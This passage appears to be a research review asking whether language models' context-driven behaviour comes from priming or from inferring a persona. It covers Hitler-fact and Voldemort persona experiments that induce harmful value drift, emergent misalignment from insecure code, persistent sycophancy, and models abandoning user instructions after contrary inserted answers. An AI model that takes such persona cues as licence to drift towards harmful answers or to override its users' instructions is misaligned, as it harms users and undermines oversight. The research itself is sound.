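A reader tried to replicate the Hitler experiment by putting 15 facts into a single user message, instead of presenting them as earlier turns of the conversation, and posted two of Llama's replies beneath the article. In one, the model remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. In the other, it inferred that the person probably came from Germany or Austria in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century and held traditional views about gender, then gave a neutral answer of its own.

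Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing. They think models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, work out which one from the examples, and then largely role-play it. This is concept inference, but the latent concept includes a task ("the user wants me to answer as this person") as well as a speaker. The reader's second example also shows, like the film-rating experiment, that a model can infer a hidden cause without acting on it.

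If the model is playing a part, the persona may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) separately measured how firmly a model adopted an identity and how far its values drifted towards harm, on scales from 0 to 1. When given 32 facts about Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 for identity and 0.09 for drift. It introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a two-sentence instruction told it to be Voldemort and answer in character instead, it scored 0.99 for identity and 0.64 for drift.

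Many combinations of model, persona and method produced high identity scores with little drift, but none produced a low identity score with high drift. Facts barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's usual behaviour. The researchers think Anthropic's training may make Claude resist new personas, and note that it rarely refused the identity questions outright. Most of these scores come from only eight samples per question, so small differences between models mean little.

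Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the models' activations. Facts about a historical figure changed what Llama said but barely changed which statements it represented as true. A model answering as Darwin could assert a discredited Victorian theory while the probe still classified the theory as false. The persona therefore affects the model's answers more than its stored knowledge, as one would expect of role-play.

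### Could associations do the same work?

A defender of priming can explain the Hitler experiment without assuming that the model infers a speaker. In the training text, each fact about Hitler's life often appears near his name, so reading one fact makes the name a little more probable, and reading several makes it much more probable. The name often appears near words about war, dictatorship and racial hatred, so those words then become more likely in answers about power or gender. Psychologists explain some priming between words in a similar way. They say that reading "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recognise because activation spreads between related ideas in memory.

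This reply explains why facts about famous people should have more effect than facts about obscure ones, since famous people have more and stronger associations. It also explains why answers to questions about power should change more than answers to questions about AI, which has little connection to Hitler. Harmless figures should cause no misalignment, because the words around their names are harmless.

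Priming also predicts the S-shaped curve, because effects that add up in log-odds produce the same curve as Bayesian updating. If a taste in music is ten times as common in text about Hitler as in text about other people, reading about it could add the logarithm of 10 to the log-odds of the Hitler persona on either account.

Another experiment by Berczi and colleagues shows that surface features can matter too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then placed answers typical of an AI assistant in its context. These answers restored 68 per cent of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14 per cent after five passes. In the lightly trained versions, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler identity more likely, even though their content was evidence against it. The researchers think the question-and-answer format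 resembled the training examples and brought the persona back before the content could counteract it. Priming would predict this effect, but an inference that gave too much weight to format would produce the same result.

The best direct test of the associative reply is a control in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues. They compared how a model represented statements the figure would have believed with statements the figure would have rejected, all of them false today. They used the truth probe to measure how much 32 items of text favoured the believed statements, relative to an empty context. The units differ between the two models, so values are comparable only within each column.

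| Text in the context | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the figure | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about the other 14 figures, mixed | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| General facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| General facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

In Llama, a mix of facts about different people produced about three-quarters of the effect of facts about the right person. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that biographical facts "prime the model to favor historically held positions" and that the specific person adds a small boost. This result is the strongest support for the associative explanation, because no single speaker fits the mixed facts. But the model could still have inferred that it should answer as someone from the past.

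In Qwen, only facts about the right person had a positive effect, which is hard to explain if biographical text in general produces the effect. The Qwen result also deserves more weight than the Llama result. The Llama numbers match those for layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that in layers 24 to 30 the probe separated true from false statements no better than chance when the text was in chat format. At the layer they used in Qwen, it separated them almost perfectly. Even in Qwen, the effect was positive for only 13 of the 15 figures, and the result concerns the model's representations, not its behaviour.

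The *Personascope* results also count against the associative reply, under which a villain's name alone should be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that it was Voldemort, without telling it to stay in character, the identity score was still 0.85, but the drift score was only 0.18. Instructions to stay in character raised the drift score to between 0.56 and 0.66, although the name and its associations were the same. Most of the harmful behaviour seems to have depended on what the model took its task to be.

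Associations between topics also do not explain why a model speaks as Hitler in the first person. A biography of Hitler would strengthen the same associations as a list of first-person answers, but it would not ordinarily lead the next speaker to claim to be him. The network must therefore keep track of who is speaking, and its associations with that speaker must influence its answers on other subjects. Tagging some of the facts can restrict the persona to questions with the same tag.

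Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion, although they change the weights and so cannot settle how a model uses its context. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model on computer code with security flaws and found that it became misaligned on unrelated subjects. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The text that could prime bad behaviour was nearly identical in the two cases, but the explanation for why someone would write it was different.

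The nonsense questions remain the hardest case for the associative reply, unless the balance of "Yes" and "No" explains the result. Ordinary text is unlikely to connect an answer about an impossible event with careless medical advice, so the model can hardly have learned from text either that association or how careless advisers answer such questions. The connection probably comes from the model itself: the persona instruction changes its internal state, that state tilts its answers, and reading the answers later restores part of the state. An internal state that shapes a speaker's answers, and that a model can recover from them, is very close to a latent concept, though a defender of priming could still call the connection an association.

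## What happens to behaviour over a long conversation?

Small influences from earlier answers can build up over a long conversation. Some behaviour persists for many turns, and some drifts steadily from where it began. Behavioural priming and concept inference both explain persistence easily, but drift is harder to reconcile with a single, fixed concept.

### Measuring persistence with a Markov chain

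In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) introduced History Echoes, a framework for measuring how long a behaviour lasts once it has appeared. They studied hallucination (giving a false answer), refusal and sycophancy in three open models with 8 to 20 billion weights. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each of six question sets. They ordered the questions so that each was similar in meaning to the one before, and used a program to label whether each answer showed the behaviour.

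They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The two states are showing the behaviour and not showing it. The probabilities below are averages over the three models for one question set, Do-Not-Answer, which contains questions that a model ought to refuse.

| Current answer | Next answer refuses | Next answer complies |
|---|---|---|
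| Refuses | 89% | 11% |
| Complies | 30% | 70% |

The trace of the transition matrix measures persistence. It is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, here 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59. If the current answer had no effect on the next, the matrix's two rows would be identical and the trace would be 1.

The excess of 0.59 equals the gap between the 89 and 30 per cent in the first column. In a Markov chain, this gap is multiplied by 0.59 with each further turn. Two turns ahead, the chance of a refusal is 83 per cent if the model refuses now and 48 per cent if it complies, a gap of 35 points. Five turns ahead, the gap is 7 points.

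Across the six question sets, the sum averaged 1.31. Refusal persisted most, at 1.57 and 1.59, and hallucination least, at 1.12 and 1.13. The sums for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

### Similar questions or earlier answers?

These figures probably overstate the influence of earlier answers, because neighbouring questions were similar. A model that ignored the conversation would still refuse a run of questions about weapons. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average sum fell to 1.06. They conclude that changing the topic removes the influence of earlier answers, but shuffling also breaks up the runs of similar questions, which could itself explain the drop.

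A better-controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B held the current question fixed and compared the model's answers after different earlier states. The sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, averaging 1.10. Results for one model aren't strictly comparable with averages over three models, but they suggest that similar questions account for much of the original persistence.

The earlier conversation still has some effect. The models always chose the most likely token, so Llama should have answered a repeated question identically unless the earlier text affected its answer. In the ordered conversations, 9 to 33 per cent of repeated questions, depending on the question set, received both kinds of answer.

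Priming predicts less carry-over when the topic changes, because the answers have less in common. Concept inference predicts this only if the concept is narrow, such as "this assistant does not discuss weapons". A broad concept, such as "this assistant is cautious", should carry over between topics. The similarity of the questions offers a simpler explanation for the effect of shuffling, which would otherwise favour priming.

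### The geometry of the activations

For the second measure in History Echoes, Simhi and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the first token of each answer, in a layer about 85 per cent of the way through the network. They averaged the activations separately for answers with and without the behaviour, then calculated the angle between the two averages. A large angle means that the model represents the two states very differently. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination.

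When a model switched from one state to the other, its activations turned through only 77 per cent of this angle on average. The researchers suggest that the activations keep a trace of the previous state, and that this history confines the model in a "geometric trap". Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles were associated with greater persistence (rank correlation 0.78).

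However, shuffling the questions nearly eliminated persistence but left the angles almost unchanged. The angle therefore seems to measure how distinctly a model represents a behaviour, rather than how strongly the conversation history keeps the model behaving that way. The proportion of the turn that activations complete doesn't match persistence well either. It was 94 per cent on one of the two refusal sets, where persistence was among the highest, compared with about half on one of the hallucination sets. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that these results are mixed and that their correlation does not establish a cause.

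### Why persistence fits both accounts

Even a perfectly controlled measurement of persistence could not separate priming from inference. Suppose that half of all conversations have a cautious adviser, who gives safe answers 80 per cent of the time, and half have a bold one, who gives them 20 per cent of the time. No answer directly affects the next. After one safe answer, there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is cautious, so the probability that the next answer is safe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By symmetry, a risky answer follows a risky one 68 per cent of the time. These two probabilities sum to 1.36, compared with 1 if there were no persistence.

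A model would produce the same figures if it inferred the adviser's type perfectly and wrote its own answers, or if it had no concept of an adviser but each answer raised the chance of another like it from 50 to 68 per cent.

Answers from further back give a little more information. In the example with two types of adviser, the latest answer changes the forecast by 36 points. When that answer was safe, the one before it still changes the forecast by 26 points. Simhi and colleagues found that the earlier answer had some influence, but far less than the latest one. That looks more like fading priming than a fixed concept, though the question two turns back was also usually less similar to the current one, which could explain some of the drop.

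### An instruction against a repeated pattern

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction and then inserted assistant answers that broke it. In the simplest case, the user asked the model to answer every question with "USA", and the researchers inserted 1 to 50 assistant answers of "EU" before the model answered a new question itself. Other conditions used whole phrases, such as "I love being helpful", or full replies, such as translations into French when the user had asked for Russian.

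Both accounts predict that models will eventually stop following the instruction. On the priming account, the effects of the inserted answers add up until they outweigh the instruction. On the inference account, the answers are evidence that the real rule differs from the stated one.

The thirteen models varied widely. With fixed words and phrases, most failed to follow the instruction at least half the time within three contrary answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only after 16, while Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95 per cent of the time after 50. Averaged over all models and conversation lengths, they followed the instruction in 27 per cent of trials with fixed words and phrases and 43 per cent with full replies.

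Unlike fixed replies, full replies require the model to engage with the question, and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested these features separately in three models. One new task required the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" in a single word. Another required it to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography. The table gives the share of trials in which each model followed the instruction.

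| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about animals or geography | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Full replies to the question | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, varying the replies helped far more than engaging with the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads can copy the exact token from earlier turns when the answers are one word, but have no single token to copy when the replies vary. They did not examine the models' activations, but the result is hard to explain by inference alone, because eight French translations make the rule "translate into French" about as clear as eight answers of "EU" make the rule "say EU".

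Llama did the reverse, following the instruction much less often when its answers varied. Camassa and Shiller call it a partial exception because, they say, it was near the maximum in both new tasks, but its rates in the writing task were 51 and 73 per cent, well below the maximum. Only two models in this comparison therefore support the case for variety.

Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its trained values or with known facts, such as "The earth is round", in 87 per cent of trials, but followed those that conflicted with them in only 6 per cent. Both accounts can describe this as a different starting point in the log-odds, set by the weights.

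### Reasoning and self-prediction

The reasoning that Hermes-4 70B wrote before answering includes apparent examples of both concept inference and behavioural priming. In one case, the model noticed that the user had asked for Russian but that the earlier translations were in French, decided that the user had probably made a mistake, and answered in French. This reads like inference about what the user wants. In another, it concluded that it should answer "USA" but wrote "EU", which reads like copying that overrode its conclusion. Camassa and Shiller chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

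The researchers also told six models in advance that the contrary answers would be written by the researchers, not by the model. On the inference account, this should make the answers weaker evidence, while simple priming should continue as before. Five models followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14 to 54 per cent, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100 to 52 per cent, and the average change across the six models was not statistically significant. The warning also included a reminder to follow the instruction, which could have helped without any inference.

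In a separate test with fixed words and phrases, the researchers asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5 per cent of the time on average, only about 10 percentage points better than always predicting the pattern, which the models followed in about 73 per cent of trials. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 93 per cent of trials but predicted that it would in only 14 per cent.

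Making a prediction also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41 per cent of the time without a prediction and 14 per cent after making one, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent. A prediction stays in the context window, so it can prime the model or serve as evidence like any other answer.

### Opinions after debate and reading

The inserted answers in that experiment were artificial. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied more ordinary activities. They recorded a model's opinions and choices, had it talk or read at length, and then asked the same questions again. To measure stated beliefs, they asked the model to choose between two positions. To measure behaviour, they asked what it would do or gave it a task, such as approving or denying an application at a border checkpoint.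 Another model then judged which position the action reflected.

In the conversations, two models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7 per cent of the questions and its behaviour on 40.6 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts and research, the figures were 72.7 and 43.3 per cent. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position less often than GPT-5 (24.9 per cent) but its behaviour about as often (40.0 per cent).

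Debate is a poor test of either account, because a model may change its answer simply after reading a good argument. The reading experiment is more relevant, since nobody was trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues gave six models up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, asked for a summary that captured the spirit of the text, and then asked about 51 political issues. GPT-OSS-120B changed its stated position on the fewest questions, 6.7 per cent, and Grok 4 on the most, 27.2 per cent. When models searched the web and wrote reports instead, the range was 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

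AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, reports that models became more conservative after conservative texts and more progressive after progressive ones. Some answers would change if researchers asked the same question twice, but random changes would not follow the politics of the text. Both the priming and inference accounts predict the direction of the change. On the priming account, political language makes similar positions more likely. On the inference account, the text and the model's own sympathetic summary are evidence about the kind of speaker who should answer next.

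To find out which parts of the text mattered, Geng and colleagues hid the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political question. With the conservative texts they chose for this test, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90 per cent of cases when given the full text and in 83 to 90 per cent with those sentences hidden. They conclude that the change comes from the broader framing rather than information about each issue. That would fit the model inferring a conservative speaker from the text, but also a general association between conservative language and conservative positions.

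The opposite test, in which Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences, weakens the conclusion. The model's positions still changed in 77 to 90 per cent of cases, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was apparently enough to change them. The test also used only three conservative texts and ten political questions, so a single case moves the result by about 3 percentage points.

The timing of the changes is harder to explain. Under persuasion, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed in the early rounds, while their behaviour changed more gradually. If one inferred persona controlled both, they should change together, unless the questions measuring them depend on the persona to different degrees. Priming might explain the delay, since arguing for a position is more like stating an opinion than taking an action. But that would not explain why, in debate, Claude's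 behaviour changed more than its stated beliefs.

### Why drift is a problem for one fixed concept

Models can also drift without an opponent or a political text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely a model's activations resembled those of its usual Assistant persona while another model played the user. It covered several subject areas, with up to 100 conversations of at most 15 turns in each. It reports little movement in coding and writing, but a marked drift away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

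Behaviour can shift somewhat even if the model is inferring a fixed concept, because each new message from the user is evidence. But the inference becomes harder to change as evidence accumulates. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent prior, it takes 18 risky answers after 20 safe ones to bring the probability of the very cautious adviser back below one half. In the toy priming formula, where 80 per cent of each push remains after every reply, four risky answers are enough to outweigh the 20 safe ones.

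Results from long coding sessions look more like the second case. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift across 23 models from 10 organisations, though some drifted almost immediately and one barely changed. Yet inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens after a long session moved every model's tone back towards the ordinary assistant's. If a model had been accumulating evidence for one unchanging persona throughout the session, such a short exchange should not have had so large an effect.

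In the same work, replacing the earlier session with a summary removed most of the original text but did not reliably remove the drift. This is hard to explain as simple priming by the earlier wording. The summary may have kept enough of the content for the model to infer the same persona again, or enough of the tone to keep priming it.

Drift may also have causes outside both accounts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model settles into the character its training reinforced most. If so, the drift would reveal a fixed disposition.

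Defenders of concept inference can allow the hidden concept to change during a conversation, so that recent answers count for more. That would explain how a short exchange can reverse a long drift. But priming that fades also gives more weight to recent answers, so this change makes the two accounts harder to tell apart.

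## Which experiments would tell the two accounts apart?

To separate the two accounts, an experiment must vary either the text of the earlier answers or what that text reveals about the speaker, while holding the other fixed. The predictions below come from the simplest version of each account. In simple priming, the effect of an earlier answer depends only on how similar it is to the later one and how far back it is. In simple inference, the model estimates one fixed type of speaker, and earlier answers affect later ones only through that estimate.

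### The same answers given freely or under orders

Suppose an experimenter inserts the same three cautious answers to money questions, word for word, into two sets of conversations. In the free set, the user just asks for advice. In the ordered set, she asks for the most conservative option each time. In both sets, she then tells the model to use its own judgement from now on and asks about surgery.

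For the model that starts with a 2 per cent belief that the adviser is very cautious, three freely chosen safe answers raise that belief to about 57 per cent, because each is four times as likely from a very cautious adviser as from any other. If the adviser was ordered to give the safe answers, the belief stays at 2 per cent, because any obedient adviser would have given them and each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The predictions for surgery below assume, as before, that a very cautious adviser has an 80 per cent chance of giving a safe answer and any other adviser a 20 per cent chance.

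| Prediction | Free answers | Ordered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a very cautious adviser, on the inference account | 57% | 2% |
| Chance of the safe medical answer, on the inference account | 54% | 21% |
| Chance of the safe medical answer, on the priming account | 54% | 54% |

For the last row, we set the priming strength to match the free case, which requires each answer, ordered or not, to shift the log-odds by about 0.49. With 100 conversations of each kind, a gap of 33 percentage points would be about five times its standard error.

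A ratio of exactly 1 is an idealisation, but even if other advisers ignored the order one time in ten and very cautious ones never did, three ordered answers would raise the belief only to about 2.7 per cent. A bigger problem is that the word "conservative" in the order might itself prime the model. The free version should therefore contain the same words without the command. For example, the user could say that some people always want the most conservative option but that the adviser should choose.

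Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a related experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay, and then rated him on four questions. The researchers asked it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge when rating him. In some conversations they told the model which essay to write, and in others they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They ran 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay type and instruction.

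Compared with the control essays, positive essays raised the ratings by 1.24 standard deviations under choice and 0.95 under orders. Negative essays lowered them by 1.09 and 0.81. The effect was therefore only about a quarter smaller under orders, whereas simple priming predicts no reduction and simple inference predicts that the effect nearly disappears. Lehr and colleagues attribute some of the change to a "context window effect", which is close to behavioural priming, and the extra change under choice to something like the human drive for consistency. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice.

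The experiment does not cleanly test either account, because an essay contains arguments, and a model might revise its opinion of Putin after reading them without concluding anything about the writer. Recommendations about money, given without arguments, would avoid this problem. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. They also report that an essay's slant affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data invalidate this evidence.

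GPT-4o may also have been trained on descriptions of the many psychology experiments in which people change their minds more after a free choice. Using unfamiliar material would not fully solve this problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests classic psychological effects on language models, notes that new material rules out word-for-word recall but not a more abstract memory of what such an experiment is supposed to show.

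### The same answers from another speaker

An experimenter can also present the three money answers as the adviser's own or as a different adviser's. Simple priming predicts the same carry-over to surgery in both cases. The inference account predicts less carry-over when the answers are a different adviser's, because that adviser's caution is little evidence of how cautious this one is.

The closest experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Gemma 3 12B first chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. It then saw either its own answer or "xx" in its place, usually with advice from a fictitious second model, and chose again. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the researchers told the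 model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the difference disappeared, with rates of 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

Simple copying does not explain the effect, because the model's answers still depended on the question. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed these wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time, but its own answers only 8.8 per cent of the time.

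This is good evidence against simple priming, in which it doesn't matter who wrote an answer. It also limits what the model could be inferring. Another model's answer might add evidence about the city, but the model's own answer doesn't, because it came from information the model already had. A model reasoning only about latitudes should therefore have given more weight to the other model's answer. The result makes sense if the model was predicting the speaker, since someone who has just said "b" will usually say "b" again. But a general habit of sticking to one's own answers would have the same effect without any estimate of what the speaker is like. The experiment also doesn't test whether a trait carries over to another subject, because the question was the same both times.

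Cummins and colleagues found that authorship made no difference, which points the other way. However, an essay, unlike the letter "b", can persuade a reader regardless of who wrote it.

### Shared words crossed with shared concepts

The earlier money answers can resemble the medical answer in wording, in the kind of adviser they suggest, in both, or in neither. An experiment that varies wording and adviser separately therefore needs four sets of money answers, one for each case. If the safe medical answer is "I would recommend the safer option", the sets might contain sentences such as these.

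| | Suggests a cautious adviser | Suggests a bold adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Shares many words with the medical answer | "I would recommend the safer option." | "I would never recommend the safer option." |
| Shares few words with it | "Leave the cash in your savings account." | "Put everything into the start-up." |

The medical answer should depend on the row if copying drives the carry-over, and on the column if inference does. As a control, people who don't know the experiment's purpose should rate how cautious each set sounds, so that the two cautious sets can be matched. The sets should also match in length.

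The experiments in which models picked up a persona from harmless facts come closest to the cell with few shared words and a matching concept. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to separate grammar from meaning in an older study, *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*. They gave InstructGPT short stories with sentences like "Ada talked with Eva. She...". After stories in which the pronoun always referred to the grammatical subject, the model more often read a later, ambiguous pronoun that way. The model did not adapt when the pronoun always referred to the giver or always to the recipient.

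Lam and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to recent patterns of syntax but less so to patterns of meaning. However, the clear syntactic effect came after 20 stories, while the test of meaning used only 12. In another experiment with 12 stories, even the syntactic effect was marginal, so the difference may partly reflect the number of stories.

Words shared by a persona's description and the test are easy to overlook in persona experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes one persona as comfortable disagreeing with others and then measures whether the model disagrees. The paper acknowledges that the result may reflect instruction following rather than a simulated trait.

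### Repetition, order and distance

Ten copies of one question and answer contain about as much text as ten different ones but much less information. An adviser who has warned against putting all one's savings into a single company will say so again if asked again, whatever her type. So on the inference account, the first answer raises the belief from 2 to 7.5 per cent and the nine repetitions add almost nothing, whereas ten safe answers to different questions would multiply the odds by about a million and make the model practically certain. On the simple priming account, the repetitions have about as much effect as ten different answers, if all are equally similar to the medical answer. Repeating a neutral exchange ten times would be a useful control, because Ren and Wang found that repetition can make some instruction-tuned models less likely to give the same answer.

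The results of reordering the evidence are harder to interpret. If priming fades, order should matter. If the model infers one fixed speaker, order should not matter, unless the model takes a late run of risky answers as a sign that the adviser changed their mind. To prevent that, the experimenter could say that the adviser gave all the answers in one sitting and that the list is in random order. Across prompts, each answer should appear equally often in each position.

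One test is to add neutral exchanges between the money answers and the medical question. The toy priming formula predicts that the influence of the money answers will fade. On the inference account, the added text should not change the model's estimate of the adviser, because it reveals nothing about the adviser. If the influence does not fade, that would not rule out priming, since repeated words in base models kept their effect at every distance tested.

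Adding a note just before the medical question that a new adviser has taken over would make this design more informative. On the inference account, the carry-over should then drop at once, with no added distance. On the simple priming account, it should barely change, because the cautious text is still nearby. A control note of the same length could say that the same adviser is back from a break.

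### One decisive counter-example

After six safe answers, the model in our example assigns a 99 per cent probability to the adviser being very cautious. Suppose she then mentions that she once bet her house on a horse race, and that a very cautious adviser is a thousand times less likely than any other to have done so. That probability falls to about 8 per cent, and the chance that the next answer is safe falls from 79 to 25 per cent. Under simple priming without fading, the reckless act would cancel only one of the six safe answers, and the other five would still make another safe answer more likely.

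A surprising remark might have a large effect just because it is surprising, as in the inverse frequency effect. The control is therefore an equally surprising remark unrelated to risk, for example that the adviser keeps an octopus.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) tested whether one error can change a whole set of learned responses. Models and people played a game with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". They answered "left" or "right" to each word and received $5 or $25 for a correct response and nothing for a wrong one. Occasionally, without warning, the correct response to every word reversed. A player who had inferred a hidden rule could reverse all four responses after one mistake, while a player who had learned four separate associations would have to relearn the response to each word.

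Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first error was reliably above chance. Only 16.2 per cent of sessions with the original open models met this standard, though larger models did so more often. Further training on similar games raised the share to 76.1 per cent. In the sessions that met the standard, accuracy jumped to about 80 per cent after one error. This jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected those sessions by their accuracy on that same trial. Across all sessions, accuracy on that trial was 45 per cent in the original models, slightly worse than guessing, and 77 per cent after the extra training.

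The models' activations support a shared hidden variable. Zeng and Wang trained a classifier to tell which rule was in force from activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It scored 0.85 in sessions that showed inference and 0.75 in the rest. They also trained the models to represent a change of rule in the same direction for every word, which raised the share of sessions showing inference to 43.2 per cent. This training grouped the activations by the rule in force, so it may have directly taught the models to distinguish the rules. Both kinds of training changed the models' weights, so the results show what such networks can learn rather than what an ordinary assistant does in conversation.

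A better sign of inference than a large reaction to a single item is that one error changes behaviour on items the error did not involve, and by about the right amount. A large reaction is not enough because a model can overreact to evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, a model that is 80 per cent sure should drop to 63 per cent when an adviser known to be right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37 per cent.

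### The same questions with different answers

The separate-session tests by Kocielnik and colleagues removed the questionnaire and the model's answers together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A better design would keep every question and either fill in high or low ratings or leave the answers blank. The blank version matters because, as the researchers note, any opening that asks about identity or values may shift later behaviour, even without an explicit instruction. If the ratings make no difference, the questions alone are responsible for any shift.

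If the ratings make a difference, both accounts can explain it, but wording half the items in reverse would help distinguish them. An independent respondent would rate "I prefer to judge for myself" high and "I usually go along with others" low, and a less independent one would do the opposite, so the two questionnaires can contain the same numbers. A model that only repeats numbers would then behave the same way after both. The experimenter could also say that someone else filled in the questionnaire, as in the experiment with another adviser.

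### The designs side by side

The table marks the designs that researchers have run, at least in a related form. The others are proposals, and versions of some may already exist.

| Design | Control | Simple priming predicts | Simple inference predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given freely or under orders | Same answers, and the words of the order in both versions | Equal carry-over | Carry-over from free answers only | **Run** with essays by Lehr and colleagues. The version with advice is a **proposal** |
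| Answers from the model or another speaker | Same answers | Equal carry-over | Carry-over from the model's own answers only | **Run** on repeated questions by Kumaran and colleagues. Carry-over to a new subject is a **proposal** |
| Shared words crossed with shared concept | Equal length and equally cautious sets | Behaviour follows the words | Behaviour follows the concept | **Partly run** by Lam and colleagues. The full crossing is a **proposal** |
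| One item ten times or ten different items | A neutral item ten times | About equal effects | Much larger effect of ten different items | **Proposal** |
| The same evidence reordered | Each answer equally often in each position | Latest answers count most, if priming fades | No change | **Run** with coin flips and questionnaire items. The version with a speaker is a **proposal** |
| Added distance, with or without a new speaker | A note of equal length that keeps the speaker | Distance matters and the speaker does not | The speaker matters and distance does not | Distance **run** with words and sentences. The change of speaker is a **proposal** |
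| One decisive counter-example | An equally surprising but irrelevant remark | Small change, mainly in similar acts | Large change in everything the concept affects | **Run** with hidden rules by Zeng and Wang. The version with a persona is a **proposal** |
| Questionnaire kept, answers swapped | Blank answers and reverse-worded items | Behaviour follows the words and numbers | Behaviour follows the trait that the answers imply | **Proposal** |

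### Changing a concept inside the model

Behaviour alone may not reveal which process produced it, so researchers also intervene on a model's activations. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, May 2026) examines priming in this way and reports results mainly for Llama-2-13B. The same three linguists had earlier reported the inverse frequency effect in larger models.

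In one experiment, researchers gave the model several sentences of one form, such as the prepositional "gave a book to her", and recorded its activations at the verb of the next sentence. They averaged these activations and added them to new sentences that had no prime before them. From the fifteenth layer onwards, this produced ordinary structural priming.

Next, the researchers found a direction in these activations that tracked verb bias, or how strongly a verb favours one form over the other. Without edits, verbs that favour the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form. Reversing the recorded bias reversed this pattern, and giving every verb the same recorded bias removed it. The recorded bias therefore affects the model's choice of form.

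But the added activations did not produce the inverse frequency effect, in which more surprising primes have more influence. The activations contained information about how surprising each prime was, and editing that information changed the model's behaviour, but without the edit the model did not use it as error-driven learning would require. Zhou and colleagues compare the added activations to the lingering activation in theories of human priming, and suggest that sensitivity to surprise requires something more. They recorded activations only at the verb, so whatever is missing may appear at another position.

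The same caution applies to any search for a persona. If researchers can identify a "cautious adviser" persona in a model's activations, they still need to show that the medical answer depends on those activations.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a test on concepts of everyday objects. Models saw examples that paired a description with a word, then had to name the object in a new description. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found a conceptual subspace, a set of directions that the middle and late layers share.

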